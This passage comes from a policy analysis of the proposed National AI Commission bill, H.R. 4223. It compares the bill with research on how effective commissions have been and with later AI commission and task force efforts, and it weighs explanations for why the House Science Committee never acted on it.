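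The aide may have exaggerated, since a government under that much pressure would probably have reorganized itself somehow. Still, Hart and Rudman's experience is the best argument for a commission that reports before anything has gone wrong. Congress could have ignored the report from Lieu's commission in 2025 and used it years later, after an AI disaster. But the report would have needed to include a usable design for an agency, which H.R. 4223 did not require.

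Both reforms mainly rearranged the government, which seems to be a common result of commissions. *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama's article in *Political Research Quarterly*, says that the reforms commissions inspire are often meant to integrate or centralize policymaking, which can help a president control the agencies. An AI regulator would also have to restrict companies, which would have had a year or more to prepare their case against it.

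### Two commissions on technology

The annual defense bill of 2018 created both the National Security Commission on AI and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which studied how to defend the country from cyberattacks. Both included outside experts, but four of the Solarium Commission's 14 members were sitting legislators, including its co-chairs, Senator Angus King of Maine and Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin. The AI commission had no sitting legislators.

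The Solarium Commission reported in March 2020. Within ten months, Congress had enacted 25 of its recommendations in another defense bill, overriding President Trump's veto, according to Tama's Good Authority article *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. One of the 25 created a national cyber director in the White House. The commission continued after its report, and its work included reviewing whether the government had carried out its advice, according to the Congressional Research Service.

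Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member AI commission. Congress had asked it how the United States could develop and use AI for national security, so it focused mostly on staying ahead of China. Some of its recommendations became law through defense bills. Three years after its final report, the Senate AI Working Group still described the commission's proposed spending level, at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defense, as a goal to reach "as soon as possible".

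This commission is weak evidence about how Congress would respond to a plan for regulating AI. More government spending on research costs AI companies nothing and may benefit them, and several of the commission's members came from large technology companies. But Congress had received the commission's long expert report on AI only two years before Lieu introduced his bill, so a shortage of advice was not the only thing holding lawmakers back.

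### What Tama measured

ThreatBeat's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* counts more than 200 commissions that the federal government has set up since 1983. Commissions have a poor reputation. Barack Obama once called forming one "the oldest Washington stunt in the book", though he later formed several. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say legislators use them to avoid blame, since they can take credit for a report if it is popular and hold the commission responsible if it isn't.

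Tama (2011), in *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, tested this reputation on all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. A commission counted only if it was temporary and advisory, included at least one private citizen and had to report within four years. He measured influence in two ways. He checked whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, in whole or in part, within two years. He also asked people who had served on the commissions and officials who dealt with the same issues to rate each commission's impact from one (none) to five (very large). He interviewed 209 people.

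The median rating was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. Tama (2011), in *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War*, concludes that commissions formed without a crisis "tend not to trigger change", as their critics say, but those formed after one often do. Commissions also did better if the executive branch created them or they had a narrow subject. Congress is slower to set up a commission and appoint its members, so the public's interest may fade before the work begins.

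Political credibility mattered more than expertise. The sponsors of H.R. 4223 promoted their commission mainly as a source of expert knowledge, but this finding suggests that its most useful feature was the equal number of seats for each party. The finding may not fully apply to AI, since a report on AI without backing from respected computer scientists would be easy to attack.

The ratings have weaknesses. Tama had between two and 20 ratings for each commission, with a median of six, and people who spent a year on a report have some reason to think it mattered. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers in Holsti and colleagues, pointed to two odd scores. A commission on terrorism led by Paul Bremer scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next 18 months. The Aspin–Brown Commission, which reviewed the intelligence agencies after the Cold War, scored only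 2.78, although Johnson thought it had led to many quiet improvements. Johnson was not neutral, because he had worked for that commission, but the Bremer score is hard to explain. Tama replied that the officials he interviewed would have known about changes behind the scenes.

A commission's influence is also hard to separate from that of the crisis that produced it. After an attack, Congress is likely to act whether or not a commission reports. Tama tried to address this with eight detailed case studies of panels on terrorism. The 9/11 Commission is the most convincing case, because its report came nearly three years after the attacks and the overhaul of the intelligence agencies began only after the report.

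Amy Zegart, another political scientist, reviewed 12 major commissions and task forces on intelligence and counterterrorism from 1991 to 2001. She found that most had called for similar reforms but that the government had done little about them. Her findings conflict with Tama's less than they appear to, because she counted a recommendation as successful only if the government carried it out, while he counted its adoption. The years she studied also had no crisis on the scale of September 11. Her test is more useful for a proposed AI agency, because an agency that exists in law but has no money or staff could do little regulating.

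All 51 panels Tama studied dealt with national security. He expected commissions on domestic subjects to follow a similar pattern after a crisis but to face more resistance when their proposals affected people's standard of living. An AI regulator falls somewhere between national security and domestic policy, since its supporters could appeal to national security but its rules would cost businesses money.

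### Which conditions matter?

A recent crisis is the best-supported explanation for why some commissions lead to action, and the evidence includes cases outside national security. In 1982 Social Security was about to run short of money, and a commission under Alan Greenspan gave both parties political cover for a compromise. Obama's 2010 commission on the federal debt had no such deadline, and Congress never enacted its plan. The product safety commission is a partial exception because it responded to no single disaster, though 30,000 deaths a year may have had the same effect.

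The evidence on whether sitting legislators help a commission is mixed. They can turn a recommendation into a bill and press their colleagues to pass it, as those on the Solarium Commission did. But they also bring party pressures. Twelve of the 18 members of Obama's debt commission were in Congress, and only 11 members approved its final plan. Tama thinks Obama should have chosen respected former legislators, who have less to gain from a public fight. James Baker, a former secretary of state who co-chaired a commission on the Iraq War, said it helped to have "has-beens" because they had "no political ax to grind". A few legislators among a larger number of outsiders looks like the best mix, though that conclusion rests on only one success.

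Funding and subpoena power help a commission investigate, but they do not seem to determine whether it persuades Congress. The privacy commission had both and failed. The 51 panels Tama studied cost an average of $3 million each, so the influential ones did not owe their influence to large budgets.

A must-pass bill is one that Congress cannot easily let fail, such as the defense bill, which it has passed every year since 1961. Legislators can attach a commission's proposals to it instead of finding time and votes for each one. The cyber commission's 25 recommendations became law this way. This approach works best for proposals that few people strongly oppose and that have some connection to defense. A licensing agency for AI companies would have been a poor fit, but limits on AI in nuclear launch might have fit well.

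Commissioners also need to agree, and more than two-thirds of the panels Tama studied issued unanimous reports. Private meetings seem to help. Slade Gorton, a Republican on the 9/11 Commission, said that over 18 months members' ties with each other became more important than their ties outside. H.R. 4223 did not require public meetings, which was a flaw if the aim was transparency but might have made agreement easier.

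Commissioners also need to promote their report. Harold Brown, who chaired the Aspin–Brown Commission after Les Aspin died, told Tama that getting anything through Congress took a "full-court press", and admitted, "We didn't make a big push." The members of the 9/11 Commission kept lobbying with private money after it closed. Tama found that journalists and legislators rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's recommendations, so there is good reason to promote only the most important ones. But publicity alone is not enough. President Johnson's commission on the riots of the 1960s sold more than two million copies of its report without significantly changing policy.

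On these conditions, H.R. 4223 does badly:

| Condition | What H.R. 4223 offered | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A recent crisis | Public alarm about ChatGPT, but no AI disaster | No |
| A narrow subject | Every kind of AI application and the whole federal government | No |
| Bipartisan credibility | Ten seats and a co-chair for each party | Yes |
| A few sitting legislators | None required | No |
| Money | None in the bill, though a spending law could have supplied it | Partly |
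| Subpoenas | None | No |
| A must-pass bill for the results | No link to one | No |
| Promotion after the report | A follow-up report a year later, then closure within 30 days | Partly |

The conditions are not equally important, and a commission can succeed without meeting every one. The 9/11 Commission did, although it had a broad subject and was created by Congress, both of which are associated with less success in Tama's statistics. He explained that much depends on how a commission does its work. H.R. 4223 left its commissioners free to do their work well.

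Even so, the lack of a crisis is a serious weakness. A final report in early 2025 would have had to persuade a new Congress and president to create a regulator when no AI disaster was forcing them to act. It might have led to smaller changes, such as more staff for NIST or better coordination between agencies, but a new regulator would have been unlikely unless a later event renewed interest in the report.

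The sponsors also could not have known what their commission would recommend. Rhett Dawson, who had run the staff of two commissions, said, "Once you create a commission, it's like watching a hog learning to ice-skate." With ten members from each party, the sponsors' commission might have proposed a bold plan for an agency or unanimously opposed creating one.

### A better-equipped commission on the economy

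In March 2026, Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, both of California, introduced a House version in April, according to Ripon Advance's *New AI commission would be established under Obernolte's bill* (2026). The commission would recommend laws to deal with economic changes caused by AI.

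The bill fixes many of the practical problems in H.R. 4223. It provides $5.25 million directly, so the commission would not have to wait for a separate spending law. The commission could hold hearings and issue subpoenas signed by its two co-chairs, one from each party. Four of its ten voting members would be sitting legislators from relevant committees, one appointed by each of the four congressional leaders. The other six would be outside experts on AI, education, job retraining or taxation. Four deputy cabinet secretaries would take part without a vote.

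Its deadlines would also be harder to delay. The interim report would be due seven months after the bill became law and the final report after 13 months, whether or not all the members had been appointed. If some seats were empty after 45 days, a majority of the members in place could do business, so one party leader could not stop the work by refusing to appoint anyone, as one could have under H.R. 4223. The secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce, Labor and Education would each have 60 days to send Congress an assessment of the final report.

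The bill's party balance is less even than that of Lieu's bill. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would appoint three members each, and the minority leaders two each. Republicans control both chambers, so they would choose six of the ten members. The bill calls for "consensus" recommendations but lets a simple majority adopt them, so the majority party's appointees could prevail on their own. That would be unwise if they wanted the credibility that made other commissions influential. The bill also bars appointees with a financial interest in the commission's duties, which could exclude some of the AI executives who would have been eligible under H.R. 4223.

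The larger difference is in the subject. The interim report would estimate AI's effects on employment in each industry over five and ten years, and on tax revenue. The final report would cover retraining, unemployment insurance, taxes and competitiveness. Members would also study openly released models, data centers' electricity use, and the safety of self-driving vehicles. The bill does not direct members to study whether the country needs an AI regulator, and it does not mention pandemics, nuclear weapons or loss of control. Jacobs's stated concern was for young people who are "absolutely terrified" that AI will take their jobs.

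This commission would meet more of the conditions than Lieu's, but its subject is easier, and even if Congress followed all its advice, nobody would gain new authority over the most powerful AI systems. The two bills will lapse, as H.R. 4223 did, if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

### Baird's six-month commission

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, proposed something closer to Lieu's idea on 23 October 2026 in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). She wrote that the heads of the leading AI companies were warning of catastrophe and asking for regulation, which industries do not normally do. She thought this should end the debate about whether the government needed to act. She wanted Congress to create a commission to work out how the government should act, with a first report due within six months.

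Baird wanted it to answer four questions:

- What is the federal government's role, and what abilities does it have or urgently need?
- What are the duties of companies that develop or use AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should companies, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

These are more pointed than the tasks in H.R. 4223, and the second assumes that somebody will enforce the rules. Baird also wanted Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews "right away", without waiting for the answers. Her commission would include congressional committee leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts, a mixture much like the Solarium Commission's.

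Her hope that Congress would be ready to act by the spring of 2027 is optimistic. Congress would first have to pass a law creating the commission, which by Straus's estimate could take another six months or more to start work. The first report might then arrive closer to the end of 2027.

Baird's own experience suggests that a private task force may be faster. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which she then led, set one up to study how intelligence agencies should share information. She says that it produced a detailed plan within six months, that agencies began to adopt the plan, and that the 9/11 Commission later drew on it. The task force needed no act of Congress, but it also had no official standing. A private panel on AI would also have to persuade the public that AI companies were not behind it.

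She cited the 9/11 Commission and the Aspin–Brown Commission as official precedents for using a commission when the world has suddenly changed. The 9/11 Commission is the most successful in Tama's study, but the Aspin–Brown Commission's rating of 2.78 is below the median. The end of the Cold War made people rethink what intelligence agencies were for, but it didn't put Congress under pressure to change them quickly. Warnings from AI executives may or may not create enough pressure. They are a stronger source of pressure than Lieu had in June 2023, but a much weaker one than an attack that has already happened.

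### Legislators instead of experts

Within six weeks of Baird's essay, the Center for American Progress, where she is a senior fellow, recommended a different kind of body in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* (2026). The center considers automated AI research, in which AI systems develop more capable AI, a threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to "act decisively".

A joint select committee is a temporary committee of senators and representatives. Congress can create one without the president's signature and can use its own staff and money, so the committee could start sooner than a commission. Its members could introduce their recommendations as bills and vote on them. They could still call outside experts as witnesses. A committee with a single subject could also work across the boundaries between existing committees, which is a reason the Congressional Research Service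 gives for using commissions.

Its weakness is that its members would be sitting politicians. Before the 9/11 Commission, the House and Senate intelligence committees ran a joint inquiry into the attacks. It uncovered important failures, but Tama reports that its members split along party lines over blame and could not agree on what to do. The 9/11 Commission had no sitting legislators and was unanimous. Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) describes an even more partisan AI commission, which House Democrats set up by themselves.

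AI has divided legislators less neatly. All 24 members of the bipartisan House task force on AI endorsed 14 specific bills, according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). Some got through committee, but none reached a vote of the whole House, for what task force member Don Beyer called "strange but real reasons". Agreement among legislators was not enough without support from the leaders who control the House schedule.

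Congress could solve that problem by promising a vote on whatever the joint committee proposed. It did this in 2011 for a joint select committee on the federal deficit, which had six members from each party. If the committee failed, large spending cuts would follow automatically. The members still could not agree on a plan, so the vote never took place.

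## Why did the bill never leave committee?

The House Science Committee appears never to have explained why it did not act on H.R. 4223, and a chair does not have to give a reason for ignoring a bill. Any explanation is therefore a hypothesis. The same committee approved at least 11 other AI bills in that Congress, so a good hypothesis should account for why it approved those bills but not Lieu's.

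### The legislative record

LegiScan lists one action on the bill, its introduction and referral on 20 June 2023, and the American Institute of Physics tracker lists only the introduction. Neither shows a hearing, a markup or a vote. Trackers can omit a hearing but are unlikely to omit a committee vote.

The official text of *H.R. 4223* (2023) names only the House Science Committee, so whether the bill advanced depended mainly on Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair.

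House leaders could have brought the commission bill to the floor without a committee vote, as they did with the debt ceiling bill in May 2023, which passed the House two days after its introduction, according to the Congressional Record. On 27 July Lieu asked the Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, to bring the commission bill to the floor, but McCarthy did not.

In the same speech, Lieu repeated that Brian Schatz would sponsor the bill in the Senate, but there is no sign that Schatz ever introduced it. This suggests that the proposal lacked a determined advocate in the chamber Democrats controlled, but it can't explain why the bill never left committee in the House, where Lucas could have acted without a Senate bill.

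There is also no sign that anyone has reintroduced the commission bill since it lapsed. Lieu instead became a co-chair of an AI commission that House Democrats launched on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) announced a package of more than 20 bipartisan AI proposals that he wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican.

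Lieu had planned a separate bill to create the AI agency, but he, Buck and Eshoo seem never to have introduced one. They may have been waiting for the commission's advice on what to put in it.

### The odds against any bill

House committees reported only about 8% of the bills introduced in the 118th Congress, so H.R. 4223 would probably have stalled whatever it contained.

Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, found that the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills and that the House produced less than one law for every two members. At that rate, no more than about 2% of House bills became law.

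The figure for both chambers is even lower. In mid-December 2024, the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive* counted nearly 19,000 bills and 137 laws, meaning that less than 1% of bills had become law. The National Archives eventually listed 274 laws, which raises the rate to about 1.4%. Even so, Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reported that no Congress since at least the 1980s had passed so few.

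Lieu's chances were worse than average because he was in the minority. Volden and Wiseman score every member on how many bills they sponsor, how far those bills get and how much the bills would change. The House average is 1.0. Republicans, who held the majority, averaged 1.44, and Democrats averaged 0.55.

These odds are good evidence that the bill's failure was normal, but they are less useful for explaining which AI bills failed. The AI bills that the committee approved were much more alike than chance and party alone would suggest. If nothing else had mattered, they should have included some research bills, some regulatory ones and perhaps a commission.

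### The AI bills that the committee approved

On 11 September 2024 the committee approved nine AI bills, all by voice vote, according to FedScoop's *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*. Two weeks later it approved two more (Axios, 2024). Several dealt with education, training or advice for small businesses. The table shows those closest in subject to Lieu's bill.

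| Bill | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Set up a national research resource to give scientists shared computing power and data |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Give NIST's AI Safety Institute a basis in law, under a new name |
| AI Development Practices Act | Have NIST catalog and evaluate ways of describing AI systems |
| Nucleic Acid Screening for Biosecurity Act | Support the screening of synthetic genetic material |
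| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Add AI flaws to a NIST database and study voluntary reporting of incidents |

This list rules out several simple explanations. The committee had time for AI and was willing to back Democrats' ideas, including the CREATE AI Act, which Eshoo championed and which was introduced after H.R. 4223. It could also move quickly. It approved Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act two days after he formally introduced it, when Lieu's bill had been waiting for almost 15 months.

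The committee also did not object to studies or new bodies as such. The incident reporting bill ordered a study of whether voluntary reporting was needed, according to the House Science Committee. The AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have established a center to study the safety of AI systems. The bill on genetic material related to one of the sponsors' worst fears, that someone might use AI to help make a virus, because screening orders for synthetic DNA is one way to stop someone from turning a plan into a pathogen.

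None of these bills, however, pointed toward binding rules for AI companies. Lucas told the meeting that they "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements", FedScoop reported. H.R. 4223 would not have imposed regulations either, but it asked for a plan for future ones. Because Lucas, the committee's chair, promoted his AI bills by saying they contained no regulation, he had little reason to approve H.R. 4223.

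Even the bill for the AI center authorized only $10 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat and a cosponsor, complained that this "significantly underfunds" the work. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, proposed removing the figure so that Congress could provide more. Lucas replied that it was "more than enough" and twice what NIST had spent on all its AI work that year, and Stevens withdrew the amendment. H.R. 4223 specified no dollar amount, so its cost is unlikely to be why it stalled.

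The bill may also have stalled for a less political reason. Most of the approved bills gave work to NIST or the National Science Foundation, which funds research, and the committee routinely handles such bills. A plan to regulate AI in banks, hospitals and cars would have reached well into other committees' jurisdictions. Lucas may have passed over the bill because he disliked regulation or because he preferred subjects his members knew. The votes don't show which, but either motive would suggest that the bill stalled because of the committee's own priorities.

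### What Republican leaders wanted

In the spring of 2023, Republican leaders did not sound hostile to a study. Before a briefing by professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy told Fox News that members could "get more knowledge before we're doing any legislation", which is close to Lieu's argument for a commission. But members could learn from professors without passing a law. In July, Mintz found no indication that House leaders supported the bill and noted that their position on bipartisan AI bills was unclear.

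By June 2024, it was clear that House Republicans would not support a new AI agency. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told Fox News that the country should not have "some new regulatory structure" and that new rules would "solve a problem that doesn't exist". He had just met with committee chairs and the Republicans working on AI, and someone at the meeting told Axios (2024) that House Republicans would not support bills that set up agencies, required licenses, spent money on research or burdened new developers. Obernolte confirmed part of this on the record, saying that Scalise had made clear where he stood on universal licensing and "spinning up new federal agencies".

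French Hill, an Arkansas Republican on the House AI task force, called a broad framework like the European Union's "premature" and wanted to consider AI sector by sector. His objection applies more directly than Scalise's to H.R. 4223, which has European-style risk tiers.

These statements are strong evidence of opposition to an agency but weaker evidence of opposition to the commission, which could have recommended something other than an agency. They also came a year after the bill went to committee, so they do not show why the committee did not act on it in 2023.

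The September votes suggest that Lucas was not simply enforcing the leaders' list, because he approved the research bills even though the list ruled out spending on research. The bills then ran into trouble at the next stage. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), a status page for the AI center bill, lists the committee's vote as the last action, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all endorsed the bill.

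The leaders' opposition therefore better explains why AI bills stalled after committee than why Lieu's bill stalled in committee. If Lucas had approved H.R. 4223, it most likely would not have received a floor vote. He may have expected this and spared his members the work of considering the bill, though there is no direct evidence that he did.

### Three weeks without a Speaker

On 3 October 2023 the House voted to remove McCarthy as Speaker, and for about three weeks Republicans could not agree on a replacement. Don Beyer, the vice chair of the AI caucus, said everything, including work on AI, had "slow[ed] down to stop", according to MeriTalk. He had hoped Congress would pass two or three AI bills by the end of the year.

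The House was without a Speaker for about three of the bill's 80 weeks, and the vacancy probably doesn't explain why the bill stalled. The bill had made no recorded progress in its 15 weeks in committee before the vacancy began in October, though some of those weeks fell in the summer recess. Nor was there any recorded attempt to revive it after Republicans chose Mike Johnson as Speaker, when it had more than a year left.

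The wider disorder in the House hurt the bill more. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill stunner* (2023), infighting among House Republicans routinely brought legislative business to a halt that year. But the House could still move fast when its leaders wanted it to. In March 2024 it passed a bill to force the sale of TikTok or ban the app, eight days after the bill was introduced, and President Biden signed the measure the following month, according to Axios (2024). Disorder made it easier for a low-priority bill to be overlooked, but it doesn't explain why this one was a low priority.

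### Schumer's forums and Biden's order

Schumer's AI forums competed with Lieu's commission from the start. Two weeks after he announced them, Mintz warned that Schumer might frustrate a bill from his own party, because both plans would gather experts and turn their advice into a framework for regulation. The forums needed no act of Congress. By the time senators had held nine of them and published a policy roadmap, the House committee had still not acted on H.R. 4223.

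President Biden's executive order on AI followed on 30 October. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. It also overlapped with the commission's first job, finding out what agencies were doing about AI. By September 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute was working on tasks from the order with more than 200 companies and other organizations.

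If these efforts took away the demand for a commission, bills that duplicated them should have stalled while bills that did something different moved ahead, which is roughly what happened. The CREATE AI Act still had a purpose because a forum cannot supply computing power to researchers, but an expert panel had become harder to justify. This also explains the missing companion bill, since Schatz, a Democrat, would have been asking the Senate to set up a second expert process while his own party's leader was running the first.

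House Republicans had no reason to defer to Schumer, so deference explains their inaction less well. Those who met with Scalise opposed both Biden's executive order and the Senate roadmap. They might have welcomed the commission as a counterweight, since they would have chosen half its members. The order was also a poor substitute for a law because the next president could cancel it, and Donald Trump's campaign platform promised to, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*.

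In February 2024, House leaders set up their own AI task force, a closer rival to the proposed commission, and made Lieu and Obernolte its co-chairs. *Leadership on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of Lieu's work published by his office that month, listed the task force first. Running one bipartisan study of AI would have given Lieu less reason to keep pressing for another. The task force can explain the silence after February, but not the eight months of silence before it.

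No one involved seems to have said publicly that the forums, the order or the task force made the commission unnecessary. The evidence that they did is their timing and their overlap with the proposed commission. This evidence is suggestive for the Senate and for Lieu himself, but weak for Lucas.

### Buck and Eshoo leave Congress

Buck resigned in March 2024, and Eshoo retired when the Congress ended. The bill had not advanced during the nine months when Buck was there to promote it, although his departure looked like the greater loss because he was the lead Republican on a Democrat's bill in a Republican House. Four Republican cosponsors remained after he left, including Marcus Molinaro of New York, whom Volden and Wiseman rank as the seventh most effective Republican in the House.

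Eshoo's approaching retirement did not stop the committee from supporting her work, since it approved her CREATE AI Act in the last months of her career.

The departures better explain why nobody revived the bill in 2025, since two of the three people who had announced it had left Congress by then.

### No larger bill to carry it

The text of a bill that never leaves committee can still become law if Congress adds it to a must-pass bill, and Volden and Wiseman found that this was common. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat who was in the minority, as Lieu was, sponsored 30 bills. None became law on its own, but Congress put much of the text of ten of them into other laws. Such text most often went into the annual defense bill.

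H.R. 4223 was not attached to a larger bill that could carry it through Congress, and a plan to regulate civilian AI was an awkward fit for the defense bill. The defense bill that Congress passed in December 2024 contained AI provisions, but they mostly directed defense agencies to run pilot programs and adopt the technology, and did not substantially regulate AI, according to Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024).

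AI bills with better prospects also failed to become law. Late in 2024, members of both parties hoped to attach a bill on the AI Safety Institute to the defense bill. The Senate's version had passed the Commerce Committee and had broad industry support, but it was left out, and its sponsors had to start over, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported. The CREATE AI Act also had to start over, and the House Science Committee approved it again in June 2026, by 29 votes to 0.

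The last bill to which the commission proposal could have been attached was a 1,547-page spending bill in December 2024, which included a measure against deepfake pornography and several aimed at China. Speaker Johnson withdrew it after Elon Musk and other opponents attacked it. The commission was not among the technology measures that Axios listed in the bill, so the withdrawal did not set Lieu back, but it shows how unreliable it was to rely on a larger bill. Axios named AI policy the year's "biggest legislative fizzle".

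No larger bill carried the proposal, which explains why it did not become law by another route, but not why Lucas took no action on the bill itself.

### A quiet death and an open refusal

The committee's priorities best explain why H.R. 4223 stalled while other bills moved. The next most important factor is that minority members' bills rarely advance, and the rival studies probably reduced any pressure to make an exception. The Speaker fight and the sponsors' departures explain little. These conclusions are inferences from what the committee did, and a single candid account from Lucas or his staff could overturn them.

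The reasons for the agency's failure are much easier to document. Nobody in the House leadership is on record as opposing Lieu's commission, whereas Scalise publicly and explicitly rejected a new regulatory structure. In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican in Schumer's bipartisan AI group, told Axios in June 2024 that he and Scalise agreed on "no new bureaucratic agency, no heavy-handed licensing regime". He added that every AI bill with a chance in the Senate that year was consistent with that view.

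Yet the idea of an AI agency survived H.R. 4223, because it had never depended on the bill. In the same month, Richard Blumenthal said he and Josh Hawley would probably introduce their licensing proposal within a couple of months and were discussing it with IBM, which opposed licensing. Hawley said Congress needed to act on AI and avoid "the same mistakes we made with Big Tech".

Passing the commission bill would not have removed the opposition to an agency. Johnson and Scalise, the House leaders who ruled out an agency in the summer of 2024, kept their posts in the next Congress. If the commission had met its deadlines and recommended an agency in early 2025, its report would have gone to them.

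## Did the House AI task force do the commission's work?

The House AI task force did part of the work that Lieu had planned for the commission. In 2024 its 24 members heard from more than 100 experts and agreed on a long list of recommendations. They did not design a regulator or a binding system of rules, and they endorsed sectoral regulation, which leaves AI to existing agencies. Lieu, who had called for a dedicated agency in January 2023, co-led the task force.

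### A panel of legislators

Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, announced the task force on 20 February 2024. By then, efforts to pass AI laws had stalled despite a year of forums and proposals, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). Each leader chose 12 members, and the 24 together sat on 20 House committees. Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in artificial intelligence, chaired the task force, with Lieu as co-chair.

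Eshoo was also a member, but Buck was not. Other members included Don Beyer, who had helped announce the nuclear launch bill, and French Hill, who thought a broad framework like the European Union's was premature.

| | National AI Commission (H.R. 4223) | House AI task force |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 20 people with a background in AI, civil society, industry or government | 24 members of the House |
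| **Who chose them** | Both parties' leaders in Congress, and the president | The Speaker and the House Democratic leader |
| **Instructions** | Review federal agencies, recommend any structures needed, develop a binding risk-based approach | Write guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals |
| **Time allowed or taken** | A year from the last appointment to the final report | Just under ten months |
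| **Output** | Three reports | One report |

Both bodies divided their seats evenly between the parties, and neither could require Congress to act on its advice. The task force had the advantage of not needing an act of Congress to create it. If Lieu's commission had filled its last seat on the day the leaders announced the task force, its final report would have been due on 20 February 2025, about two months after the task force finished. An interim report to Congress, with proposals for urgent action, would have been due in August 2024.

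The task force's instructions favored regulation less than the commission's did. H.R. 4223 directed the commission to reduce the harms of AI "through regulation". The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) announced that the task force would explore how America could keep leading the world in AI, while considering guardrails "that may be appropriate". Members could follow that instruction and still decide against guardrails. Obernolte sounded more ambitious on the day of the announcement, promising a report on "the regulatory standards and congressional actions needed" to protect consumers and encourage investment. According to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*, the group would not write legislation itself.

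The larger difference was that the task force was less independent. A professor or retired official on Lieu's commission could have recommended something party leaders disliked without risking a career in Congress, but task force members depended on those leaders for floor votes and committee seats. They also had to consult the existing committees on their proposals, and some of those committees might have lost authority to a new AI agency. Four months into the task force's work, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise publicly ruled out a new regulatory structure. After that, any Republican member who wanted to recommend an agency would have had to contradict him in an election year.

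The task force would also have broken the commission's membership rules. Under H.R. 4223, no single background could account for a majority of the seats, but all 24 members of the task force came from government. Several also had technical training, but experts from companies, universities and civil society took part only as guests, who could answer the members' questions but not vote on the report.

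Legislators do have one advantage over outside experts in that they can introduce their own recommendations as bills, as Lieu and Obernolte eventually did.

### What the report recommended

The task force published its report on 17 December 2024. The report has 253 pages, with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters (Iyer and Hendrix, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, 2024). Its subjects include health care, farming, data privacy, energy and the government's own use of AI. The 118th Congress had 17 days left, so any action would have to come from the next one. Republicans were about to take full control of Congress and the White House (Bloomberg Government, *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap*, 2024).

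Two of the report's guiding principles concern the question Lieu had wanted a commission to answer. The first is that Congress should keep a sectoral structure, in which each regulator uses its existing authority to regulate AI in its own field. The task force also wanted Congress to make sure these regulators had the tools and expertise they needed. None of the 89 recommendations was for a new AI regulator.

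The other principle was to take an incremental approach. The task force thought it unreasonable to expect Congress to settle AI policy with one law, since the technology was changing so quickly. It thought lawmakers should act in stages and keep returning to the subject. H.R. 4223 had asked for nearly the opposite, a comprehensive framework.

The incremental approach is sensible if Congress can keep passing AI laws. Lieu had argued in January 2023 that it could not. Sectoral regulators can fill some of the gap by writing rules under the laws they already enforce, but when a regulator lacks the necessary power, only Congress can grant it. The task force's experience supports Lieu's earlier view, since none of the 14 bills its members endorsed reached a vote of the full House.

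Business groups liked the task force's report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) welcomed recommendations that "closely align" with its own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". Lieu's bill also called for a risk-based approach, but a binding one, so supporters of quite different policies could use the same phrase.

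### General-purpose systems and catastrophic risk

Sectoral regulation is weakest for general-purpose models, which belong to no sector. A banking regulator can examine a lending program built on such a model, but it isn't responsible for testing the model itself before release.

H.R. 4223 would have required the commission to consider whether any government structure could oversee powerful general-purpose systems. The task force didn't give that question its own chapter, but came closest to it in a chapter on open and closed systems, where it found limited evidence for restricting openly released models. It recommended that Congress focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats and continue to monitor the risks of open models. Much like Lieu in 2023, the task force was undecided but leaned toward openness.

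The task force briefly addressed the two catastrophes that the sponsors of H.R. 4223 feared most. It recommended that Congress evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of what AI can do, and that lawmakers continue to oversee the military's policies on autonomous weapons. Both recommendations call for examining a danger further, and neither would restrict what anyone does. The task force's report also has no chapter on loss of control.

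In its chapter on federal and state law, the task force recommended that Congress commission a study of existing laws and regulations affecting AI in different sectors. This overlaps heavily with the commission's first job, reviewing federal agencies. The task force had therefore endorsed sectoral regulation before anyone had established how well existing rules covered the sectors. That endorsement may still have been right, but the commission's sponsors had wanted the review to come first.

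### Had Lieu changed his mind?

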